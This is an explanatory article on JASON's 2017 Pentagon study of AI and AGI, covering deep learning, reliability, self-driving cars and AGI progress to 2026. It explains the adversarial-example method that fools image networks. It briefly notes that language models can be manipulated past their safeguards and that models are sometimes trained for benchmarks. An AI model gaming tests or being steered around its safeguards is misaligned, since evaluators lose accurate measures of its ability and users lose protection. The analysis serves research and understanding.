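# JASON's 2017 study for the Pentagon on artificial intelligence and artificial general intelligence

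## What was the JASON study, and what was it asked to do?

JASON, a group of independent scientists, wrote *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* for the US Department of Defense (DoD) and released it in January 2017. The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sponsored the study. JASON judged that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had revolutionised artificial intelligence but was still weak on reliability and other qualities that engineers expect of a finished product. It saw no sign of a similar revolution in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could perform any task a human might do. It made six recommendations on research spending, data and hardware.

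### The JASONs

About 20 physicists, most of them theorists, founded JASON in January 1960 to advise the government on nuclear matters after Sputnik. Mildred Goldberger, a founder's wife, took the name from the Greek myth, and it is not an acronym. Only JASON's management can invite a new member. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) described 30 to 40 scientists, mostly eminent academics with top-secret clearances, who spent six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, answering questions from government agencies. By then only half were physicists, since the group had taken in biologists, computer scientists, mathematicians and others. Between half and three-quarters of its studies were secret. MITRE, a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the government, handles JASON's administration.

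JASON's members guard their independence. In the early 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told JASON to admit three people it had chosen. JASON refused, and lost its contracting channel and the source of nearly half its budget. The research and engineering office directly above DARPA then took the group on, and later commissioned the AI study.

JASON gives technical advice and stays out of policy. It is known for rejecting bad ideas, and one sponsor told Finkbeiner that handing the group an unworkable technology was "like throwing raw meat to a lion". The Pentagon followed JASON's advice to drop an army programme for an electric rail gun, which would have needed too many unlikely technical advances to fit on a tank.

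### The commission and its limits

DoD began its statement of work by saying that self-driving cars, planetary probes and other robots worked reasonably well in narrow, well-specified settings but much less well in the open, uncertain ones that matter to the military. To fix this, it proposed to "develop the science base for general machine intelligence". It asked JASON four yes-or-no questions: whether the breakthroughs had arrived that would let machines acquire knowledge in a general way; whether machines could reason and plan in large, partly unknown domains; whether neuroscientists understood social cognition well enough to help engineers build systems that people trust and that represent their users' goals; and whether anyone could verify that such agents would do what people want. JASON answered "Generally speaking, no" to the first and gave none of the others an unqualified yes.

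In the body of the report, the group described its task more broadly, as explaining the recent advances to readers with a technical background but no knowledge of computer science, discussing how those advances might or might not relate to AGI, and saying what special role DoD could play in supporting basic research. David Han, the Pentagon research manager who arranged the briefings, had called his own talk "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence", but the report was mostly a tutorial on deep learning, with a warning about its engineering. The chapter on how deep learning works runs to seventeen pages, while the introduction covers AGI in under two.

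Seventeen people briefed the group on three days in June and July 2016. Nine were university researchers, including Stuart Russell and Jitendra Malik of Berkeley. Seven came from government, six of them from DoD. Peter Norvig of Google was the only one from a company. That seems like little industry input, given JASON's own finding that, increasingly, only large organisations with big datasets and "large farms of GPUs" (graphics chips) could do cutting-edge research.

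The group also stated that it looked only at "6.1" research, the Pentagon's budget category for basic research, and that every briefing was unclassified. Nobody briefed it on systems that DoD was developing or on established procurement programmes. The study is therefore good evidence of what open science supported in 2016, but not of what the Pentagon was building.

### Why the Pentagon asked in 2016

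Earlier that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. JASON did not think the victory showed artificial intelligence becoming "as good as the real thing", as a 1997 *New York Times* article had predicted such a win would. The group found no breakthrough in general machine cognition in AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a massive search through possible moves and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score).

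There was also public alarm about AI at the time. In January 2015, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed an open letter that acknowledged AI's benefits and warned of its dangers. Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". DoD cited the letter by name in its question about verification, so it evidently wanted a response. JASON replied that most computer scientists found such claims "at best uninformed".

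DoD's own interest was strategic. In Pentagon vocabulary an "offset" is a technical lead that makes up for an opponent's other strengths. Nuclear weapons were the first, precision-guided munitions the second. The Third Offset Strategy sought a new advantage over rivals of nearly equal strength, with AI as its key technology. As the Pentagon presented it to JASON, the strategy included:

- learning systems that react faster than people can
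- joint decision-making by humans and machines
- machine assistance for people, especially in combat
- cooperation between manned and unmanned craft
- networked autonomous weapons that can operate amid cyber and electronic warfare

JASON's view was that basic AI research would supply technology for all of these and that none of them depended on progress in AGI.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

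z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and then a = f(z)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and a is the output, which goes to the neurons in the next layer. In a network that recognises pictures, the first layer holds the pixel values and the last layer has one neuron for each category, such as "panda" or "gibbon".

By 2017 most networks used a function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a bend like the one at zero, any stack of layers is mathematically equivalent to a single linear step, which can separate two categories only with a straight cut. The early networks of the 1960s, called perceptrons, had this limitation and could not learn even "exclusive or", the rule that gives "true" when exactly one of two inputs is true.

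Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The network receives an example from a set of labelled data, that is, data with the correct answer attached. It computes an output, and the training program compares this with the label y. A common measure of the error is ½(y − a)². Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and the program moves the weight a little that way. For a single neuron, the rule that JASON derives in an appendix is

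change in wᵢ = −η (a − y) f′(z) xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and f′(z) is the slope of the function at z.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, the brightness of two pixels, with values 1 and 2. Its weights are 0.1 and 0.2, and it has no bias. The output is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, but the label is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a slope of 1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and the second by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10. The second weight changes more because its pixel is brighter and so has more influence on the output. The output is now 0.15 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 = 0.75, and each further round halves the remaining gap, so the next output is 0.875.

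In a deep network, a weight near the input affects the result only through all the later layers. Back-propagation, the method for handling this, goes back to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, reusing numbers from the forward pass, so one backward sweep gives a correction for every weight. At each layer, the correction is multiplied by a weight and by the slope of the function that the layer applies to its sums. Older networks used an S-shaped function whose slope never exceeds 0.25. With weights of about 1, ten such layers shrink the correction to less than a millionth of its size, and the early layers hardly learn. Newer networks use a function with a slope of 1 for every positive sum, which eases the problem.

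All the basic ideas were in place by the 1980s. JASON attributed the delay of more than twenty years to a lack of labelled data and sufficiently powerful hardware. A large training set held around a million examples, and training went through the whole set several tens of times, which meant tens of millions of passes forward and back through a network with millions of weights. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first developed to put images on screens, suited this work because both jobs consist of matrix arithmetic that a chip can split into many parallel pieces.

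Network design helped too. An edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, so a convolutional network slides one small set of weights across the whole image. Connecting every pixel of a 28-by-28 image to every neuron of a 24-by-24 layer takes more than 450,000 weights, while a convolutional layer that looks at 5-by-5 patches needs 25 weights and a bias.

The turning point came in 2012, when AlexNet, a network trained on GPUs, won a competition to classify labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. Other fields followed quickly. Google's speech group reported that its error rate on single words fell from 23% to 8% between 2013 and 2015. JASON thought the shortage of large labelled datasets was perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning in any particular application.

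### Publication and influence

The study reached the public in January 2017 through a post by Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, an independent policy research group. Much of the post was about the difficulty of validating AI for military use, but the press focused on killer robots. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, went well beyond the study, which had reported no present sign of a revolution in AGI but had not ruled out a later one. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to humanity's future, told Motherboard that he too thought existential threats unlikely in the near term. He considered autonomous weapons the urgent issue and wanted a treaty on them.

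DoD told Motherboard that it reads and carefully considers all of JASON's reports when it decides on research investments. Aftergood called the reports "purely advisory" but "often influential", and useful to officials as a "reality check". Finkbeiner found their influence hard to gauge, because JASON does not formally track what becomes of its studies and most of them disappear into secret programmes or the government bureaucracy. A former intelligence official quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) had come across just one JASON study in more than a decade of work, and thought that its findings "didn't really represent reality".

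### The contract dispute of 2019

Two years after the AI study, JASON nearly lost its institutional home. MITRE held a five-year contract under which any federal agency could order a JASON study. Aftergood (2019) reported in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* that on March 28, 2019, days before the contract expired, DoD cancelled the competition for a new one and offered to pay for a single study instead. The department told Defense News that its research office now needed only one study and that the change made "the most economic sense". According to FAS's *JASON Abides*, Mike Griffin, then under secretary for research and engineering, refused to renew the sponsorship.

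The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads and had JASON studies under way, temporarily took over the group. In a May 3 letter quoted in *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (Aftergood, 2019), members of Congress from both parties protested that the cancellation "could damage our national security". That December, Congress ordered DoD to make a new arrangement with JASON. In the *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (U.S. Congress, 2019), House and Senate negotiators asked for a contract that other agencies could also use, as they had used the old one. DoD still requested no money for JASON in fiscal 2021, and the House added $3 million to cover the group's overheads.

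JASON has been back under a Pentagon contract since 2021. MITRE, the only bidder, again won the contract to manage it, worth up to about $47 million, according to HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts. New orders could be placed under that contract until August 27, 2026, but a one-year support order worth up to $7 million lasts until the end of February 2027 (HigherGov, 2026). In May 2026 DoD began looking for a university-affiliated or federally funded research centre to run the programme under a follow-on contract. According to the notice in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, JASON had about 70 members, roughly twice as many as in 2011.

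## What limits did JASON see in deep learning, and do they still hold?

JASON had two main reservations about deep learning. The technique needed more labelled data than most users had, and engineers had no established way to show that a trained network was reliable. Language models have since greatly reduced the need for labelled data by learning from ordinary text. Progress on reliability has been slower. Researchers can now prove some properties of small networks, but their methods work poorly on large ones.

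### The shortage of labelled data

The labels in a data set are the correct answers, and someone usually has to supply them by hand. JASON described several ways to manage with fewer labels. Transfer learning starts with a network that has already learned from a large collection such as ImageNet. Its early layers detect features that are useful in almost any picture, so engineers freeze those layers and retrain only the last few on a small data set. Data augmentation makes altered copies of each picture. Combining five crops, two mirrorings, five warps, five exposures and five colour balances turns one photograph into 5 × 2 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,250. An autoencoder learns to encode a picture and then rebuild it. The original picture serves as the correct answer, so for an autoencoder "any dataset is a labeled data set".

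The same is true of text, and this turned out to matter far more. In one paragraph on recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, JASON explained how to train a language model by feeding in a sentence one word at a time and giving the next word as the correct output. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a policy report for the New Lines Institute, a US think tank, illustrates the method with the sentence "The dog chased the car". A network that has received "The dog chased the" might predict "tree". The next word in the text is "car", so training makes "car" more likely next time. The full five-word sentence yields four training examples without anyone having to label it.

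JASON suggested that such a network could help translate sentences or answer questions about them. It discussed the method under the heading "Dealing with Small Data Sets" but did not present it as a solution to the shortage of labels.

The transformer, the network design that made the method work on a huge scale, appeared later in 2017. For each word in a text, it calculates how much weight to give to other words, a mechanism its inventors called attention. JASON had a short passage on "attention networks", but these were image systems in which a simple network picked out the interesting regions of a picture so that a more complex one did not have to process areas such as empty sky. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls the transformer a major breakthrough. OpenAI built its first GPT language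 model on it in 2018. By 2020 GPT-3 had been trained on text from the internet and had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest image network in JASON's comparison.

Labelled examples still matter for specialised work. A company that wants a network to spot a rare turbine fault needs pictures of that fault, and the internet may have very few. But the company can now start with a model that has already learned a lot, which is transfer learning on a scale that JASON did not foresee.

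### JASON's other bets

JASON worried that the success of deep learning was overshadowing other promising work. It ranked reinforcement learning first among the alternatives, because a computer that learns by trial and error generates its own training data. DeepMind had applied the method to 43 Atari games. The program received only the screen pixels and an instruction to maximise the score, and it beat human players at about half the games.

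This bet succeeded. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had reached the 99.8th percentile in Codeforces programming contests, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, from May 2024. The National Academies study of defence software credited reinforcement learning with the advance. But the method can still produce brittle skills. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone, trained with reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it.

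JASON also had high hopes for graphical models, which link many uncertain quantities by their probabilities. A user enters the known quantities, and the model calculates the likely values of the rest. Probabilistic programming languages make such models easier to write. In JASON's main example, Brenden Lake and colleagues wrote a program that drew invented letters by choosing the number, shape and position of the pen strokes at random. By working backwards from a picture to the strokes that probably made it, the system could recognise a new letter after a single example, whereas a deep network would have needed many.

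For defence, Stuart Russell and colleagues had also modelled the signals that natural earthquakes produce at the 147 seismic stations used to detect secret nuclear tests. They expected the system to reduce missed nuclear events by about 60%. Such models remain useful in specialised work, but they did not become the main way to learn from few examples. Large language models took over much of that role. After training on vast amounts of text, they can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in a prompt.

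Hybrid architectures, which combine a neural network with other components, have done better. JASON cited AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with search. Language models now work as agents that use other software to find information, check results and take actions. The National Academies also described systems that check a model's answer using formal methods, meaning software that reasons by strict logic, and return it to the model for another attempt if it is wrong. The network is usually more central to these systems than JASON expected, but they are still the kind of hybrid it recommended.

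The fields in which JASON did not expect leaps forward included the capture of expert judgment and "rule-based systems designed for error-free response". That is a little awkward, since JASON found error-free response lacking in deep learning. Carchidi wants to revive rule-based methods by having the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and logic, for uses in which a failure could hurt someone.

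### The "ilities"

JASON used "ilities" as shorthand for the qualities that engineers expect of a finished product, such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. It also included "attackability", or how easily an enemy can make the system fail. To judge deep learning's maturity, it borrowed a scheme from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who asked in 1990 whether software engineering was engineering. In Shaw's account, a field begins as a craft practiced by virtuosos and talented amateurs. It enters a second, commercial stage when skilled workers can make a product by following procedures that experience has shown to work. It becomes professional engineering only when it also has a science behind it, with quantitative analysis and trained professionals. Compiler writing, which produces the programs that translate code into machine instructions, had gone from art to rigorous discipline.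 JASON placed deep learning "somewhere early in the second stage".

JASON doubted that deep learning would mature as other software had. Ordinary software methods can make the code that runs a network dependable. The difficulty is the network's millions or billions of weights, whose values depend on the training data, the order of that data and the training algorithm. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different weights and will probably disagree on some unusual inputs. An engineer cannot work out what a network will do by reading its weights, so JASON called a network's response to all possible inputs "unknowable".

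That claim is too strong if taken literally, because a trained network is a fixed calculation, and anyone who has the weights can compute its response to any particular input. But there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million values. If each value has 256 possible levels, the number of possible pictures has more than seven million digits. Testing can cover only a minute fraction of them, so a guarantee has to come from a proof that covers many inputs at once.

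### The panda and the gibbon

JASON used an experiment by Google researchers to illustrate the errors that testing can miss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph that an image network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They added a pattern that looks like coloured noise, multiplied by 0.007. The picture still looked like the same panda to a person, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The change to each pixel value was about the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

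The researchers calculated the pattern with a short formula:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the network's error on the correct label, "panda". The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for every value in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, and ε, here 0.007, sets its size. Back-propagation computes the gradient in one pass. The formula pushes the picture away from "panda" without targeting any other label, and the network happened to classify this result as "gibbon". JASON's description of the pattern as the most direct route from the panda to the gibbon region is therefore inaccurate.

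A step that small can have a large effect because a picture has so many values. Consider the weighted sum inside a neuron with *n* inputs. If the average size of a weight is *m*, and every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by

ε × m × n

If the neuron takes in all three million values of JASON's picture and every weight has a size of 0.01, the sum grows by 0.007 × 0.01 × 3,000,000 = 210. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the sum by only 0.007 × 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 0.12, because the increases and decreases would nearly cancel.

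Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the networks' vulnerability mainly to their overly linear behavior and the many dimensions of their inputs. JASON cited the experiment but explained the vulnerability differently. It argued that pictures of real things occupy thin, tangled surfaces, or manifolds, within the enormous space of possible pictures, and that the boundaries between categories are so intricate that "there will always be pockets which are misclassified".

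However, attacks can also succeed against models without intricate boundaries. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s using a flat boundary. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although the attack changed each pixel by a much larger amount, 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink).

If ordinary training causes the misclassified pockets, engineers can change the training, but if the pockets are inevitable, they can only work around them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network that read handwritten digits on adversarial examples as well, recomputing them as the network changed. Its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, which is still high for an easy task, and its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was 81.4%.

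A later test counted against the linear explanation, at least for deep networks. A network that uses the common function with a bend at zero consists of many linear pieces joined at creases. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to calculate exactly where a straight line between two inputs crosses these creases. If the linear explanation were right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece, but in several networks they lay on different ones. Small changes to the input still add up, but the network's response bends along the way, so neither JASON's explanation nor the linear one seems complete.

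### Reliability and verification today

Even the best image classifiers still make far more errors than a safety-critical system can allow. The National Academies committee on safety-critical systems reported that the best accuracy on the ImageNet test was 97.0% at the end of 2024. Safety engineers commonly expect an error rate of one in a billion from a system that could injure people, and an error rate of 3% is 30 million times higher. The comparison is rough, since most misclassified photographs would harm nobody, but the committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods could not close the gap alone.

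Engineers can try to close this gap by combining components. If six detectors each failed 3% of the time, and their failures were independent, all six would fail together less than once in a billion cases (0.03⁶ ≈ 0.0000000007). But networks that do the same job tend to fail together. The National Academies study of defence software noted that an adversarial input for one network often works on others, even if they were trained on different data. Adding a different kind of sensor is therefore safer, such as radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A network that reliably reported its own uncertainty would also help, because the system could slow down or hand over control when uncertainty was high. JASON also suggested surrounding a network with other components that supervise it.

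Researchers have also made progress on proving how a network will behave. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The usual check was to try a finite set of situations, but their method gave the network's exact output at every point along a line, such as every distance of an approaching aircraft. In one head-on encounter, it revealed a stretch that the sampled points had missed, where the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong left". They also found a region behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could prompt the network to advise a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

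This partly answers JASON's claim that a network's behavior is "unknowable". The calculation often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 neurons, but it covers only lines, which contain a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Methods that cover whole regions either take far longer as networks grow or give less precise answers. In 2025 the National Academies reported that formal methods could prove particular networks robust but had difficulty with large ones. That difficulty matters for language models, which have billions of parameters.

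Explaining a network's decisions is also hard. One popular technique, integrated gradients, divides responsibility for an output among the inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the usual approximation with an exact calculation on three image networks and found errors of 25% to 45%. Even an exact result shows only which pixels mattered. The National Academies committee found explanation "virtually impossible" so far for the largest models.

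Language models have brought further problems. They sometimes give false answers fluently and confidently, and people can manipulate them into ignoring their safeguards. Carchidi argued in March 2026 that complex models still could not be guaranteed to be accurate, or even to give the same answer twice. The National Academies committee called for "a new engineering discipline" to build machine learning safely into physical systems. By Shaw's scheme, the field had still not reached professional engineering, and JASON's judgment on this point has held up well.

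### Self-driving cars

A machine can be useful without a mathematical guarantee if it builds up a good enough record. Self-driving cars are the clearest test of this. In its executive summary, JASON stated that deep learning had made them practical and that they were "limited less by technology than by policy". It was much more cautious in Chapter 7, on military uses, where it warned that "going down this path will require at least a decade of challenging work".

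"This path" meant developing autonomous ground vehicles for the armed forces, for combat support or logistics, so the ten years were not a forecast for civilian cars. But JASON based the warning on civilian experience. After millions of hours of road tests, it wrote, performance was "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments", which is hard to reconcile with the summary. The chapter listed snow, roads without lane markings, careless children and windblown rubbish bins among the difficulties of driving. After recent construction, a car would also have to tell new lane markings from old, misleading ones. JASON thought the military was more likely to end up with driver assistance than full autonomy. It imagined convoys with a driver only in the first truck, and asked what would happen if a traffic light changed when only half the convoy had passed.

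Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that by late 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was giving driverless rides in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas. By the company's own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. So the technology did become practical on many city streets, but it took years of further work after JASON declared it nearly ready.

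Self-driving cars still had trouble with unusual situations. Carchidi recounts that when a power cut disabled traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and the problem recurred despite Waymo's corrective steps.

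Waymo then stopped its freeway rides across the country, although the order applied only to California. Potter noted that it was the company's second freeway halt of the year. Before the halt, Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

A regulator had stopped the cars because they kept driving into construction zones, and it made their return depend on a fix. Policy was therefore the limit only in a narrow sense. Chapter 7 was a better guide than the executive summary, because it had listed recent construction as a hard case almost ten years earlier.

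## Why did JASON see no sign of AGI, and what happened next?

JASON saw no sign of a revolution in AGI because each of the methods advancing fastest at the time learned only one kind of task. That was a fair description of the field in 2016, but over the next decade, networks trained to predict text became able to do a wide range of intellectual work. By late 2026, language models were helping to prove famous theorems and finishing software tasks that take a person a week. Experts disagreed over whether to call them AGI.

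### The argument

JASON treated AGI mainly as a field of research. It listed seven sub-fields of AI and classed AGI as a small part of one of them, knowledge representation and reasoning. Few people worked on AGI, and its fame among futurists and science fiction writers was out of proportion to its results.

The rapid progress was in methods aimed at specific tasks. Engineers trained one network on labelled photographs and another on recorded speech, and neither could perform the other's task. JASON wrote in its answers to DoD's questions that AI "continues to advance in a domain specific manner". It accepted that deep learning worked in some open, partly unknown settings, notably city streets, but denied that this came from "the creation of elements of general intelligence".

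JASON inferred from the history of board games that a special-purpose machine can do a task that seems to need general intelligence. People had once thought that chess required subtle human strategy. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with a modest amount of chess knowledge and a huge amount of fast, blind search. Go was supposed to need intuition, but AlphaGo, also built for a single game, won in 2016. JASON concluded that the technologies behind AI's "golden age" "may impact AGI only modestly".

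The games show that AlphaGo's victory was not proof of general intelligence. To conclude that the methods behind it would stay narrow, JASON also had to assume that each new ability would need its own data and engineering.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) had made that assumption explicit. Its 17-member panel wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) that each application required "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". JASON quoted a different passage, in which the panel saw no reason to fear AI as "an imminent threat to humankind". The panel wrote that nobody had yet built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that nobody was likely to do so soon. It also doubted that superhuman robots were possible. But the report covered life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and left out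 military uses, so it was a limited authority for a Pentagon study.

JASON made the same distinction between narrow and general systems when it discussed weapons. The X-47B was an unmanned jet that could land on an aircraft carrier. The Sea Hunter was an unmanned ship for tracking quiet submarines. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot, could demand a spoken password and shoot anyone who failed to give it. JASON considered such machines "not even a small step" towards AGI. In its view, the word "autonomy" confused the freedom to choose one's own goals with the ability to follow complicated rules automatically, and the phrase "autonomous weapons" added to the public's confusion. The distinction is sound, but a sentry robot can still shoot the wrong person without having any goals of its own.

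### The tip bag

One of JASON's examples, however, showed what machines still could not do. In a street scene, computer vision could outline one person, estimate another's pose and recognise that a third was playing an accordion. But no machine of the time could answer the question "Will person B put some money into Person C's tip bag?", because that takes some knowledge of street musicians and of what passers-by are likely to do.

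Yet JASON saw "no clear, bright line" between the abilities machines already had and those that seemed to need AGI. JASON thought it "by no means impossible" for deep learning to discuss the tip bag plausibly, given a data set that captured enough of human activity.

Something close to this happened. Much of the data turned out to be ordinary writing, in which people describe busking, tipping and almost everything else they do. GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, accepted pictures as well as text and could discuss what was happening in a photograph.

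Seven of JASON's 17 briefings had general or human-level intelligence in the title. John Laird of the University of Michigan, for example, spoke about cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole artificial mind with parts such as memory and reasoning. JASON correctly listed "biomimetic cognitive systems", which imitate living minds, among the areas not poised to leap forward. But slow progress in the field called AGI was weak evidence about whether general ability might come from somewhere else, and general ability later came from deep learning, the method JASON had praised most.

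### Breadth came before long-term goals

JASON described AGI as machines capable of "sustaining long-term goals and intent" or, more generally, of performing any intellectual task that a human can. It took the second part of this definition from Wikipedia. Its executive summary left out the word "intellectual", so by that version AGI would also have to do jobs such as plumbing and nursing. JASON treated pursuing long-term goals and handling a wide range of tasks as two aspects of one ability, but AI systems acquired them separately.

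AI systems gained breadth before they gained long-term goals. A network that learns to predict the next word in text on every subject has to learn something about each one. GPT-3, in 2020, could translate, answer general-knowledge questions, do simple sums and write passable news stories without separate training for each. ChatGPT brought this kind of model to the public in November 2022. Such models had no long-term goals in any ordinary sense. They answered a prompt and stopped, and at first they kept nothing between conversations.

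Endurance took longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it by comparison with people. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The model's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which p is 50%. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

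The first three figures below come from a review of the method on the blog emptysqua.re, and the fourth comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, a technology news site.

| Model | Year | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
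| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

Assuming a 40-hour working week, that is a 72,000-fold increase, or about 16 doublings, in less than eight years. The comparison is approximate. METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable with its older tasks, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a new set with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal, the length was now doubling about every 3.6 months.

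A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work unattended. Models usually finish faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model succeeds on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR compares models with someone new to the project. Most of its older tasks were self-contained, and a computer could check whether they had been completed successfully.

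Results went further in mathematics, which also has such criteria. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out, and many considered it the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

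The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers also accepted the proof, including some written by outsiders in other programming languages.

Alpöge had guided Claude through months of work. But Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them obtained from a single prompt. Claude also writes software, summarises documents and holds conversations, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Someone in JASON's position would therefore be wrong to treat mathematics as just another narrow task that computers had learned, like chess.

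It is unclear whether such systems have "long-term goals and intent". They can keep working towards a goal through many steps, which no machine could do across such a range of tasks in 2016, but the goal normally comes from a user. When it discussed weapons, JASON used a stricter test, "the ability to set independent goals or intent", and success on long tasks does not show that a model meets it.

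### Is it AGI?

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that November, "almost" AGI. He described it as "jagged" because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and dealings with other people, and therefore most whole jobs.

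Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, gave models their own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two newest, met the standard for an employee.

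Hong and colleagues suggested that models look better on benchmarks because test designers often choose easily graded tasks and measure progress against older models instead of people, and because developers sometimes train models for the test.

METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, cites reinforcement learning as one reason. The method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

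These failures show that no model could yet do "any task that a human might do". But JASON also distinguished AI, which is "oriented around specific tasks", from AGI, which "seeks general cognitive abilities". By that distinction, the models of 2026 are much closer to AGI than to the AI of 2016.

JASON observed that the boundary between AI and AGI "keeps being shifted by AI successes, and will continue to be". Moving it after programs won at chess and Go was reasonable, because those programs could do little else. That justification is weaker for language models, which can do a wide range of tasks, though critics can still point to their poor judgment and uneven quality.

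### "At best uninformed"

JASON dismissed existential threats on the same grounds. It wrote, without citing a survey, that claims of such threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, because they came from dire predictions about AGI and did not match the directions in which AI was advancing fastest.

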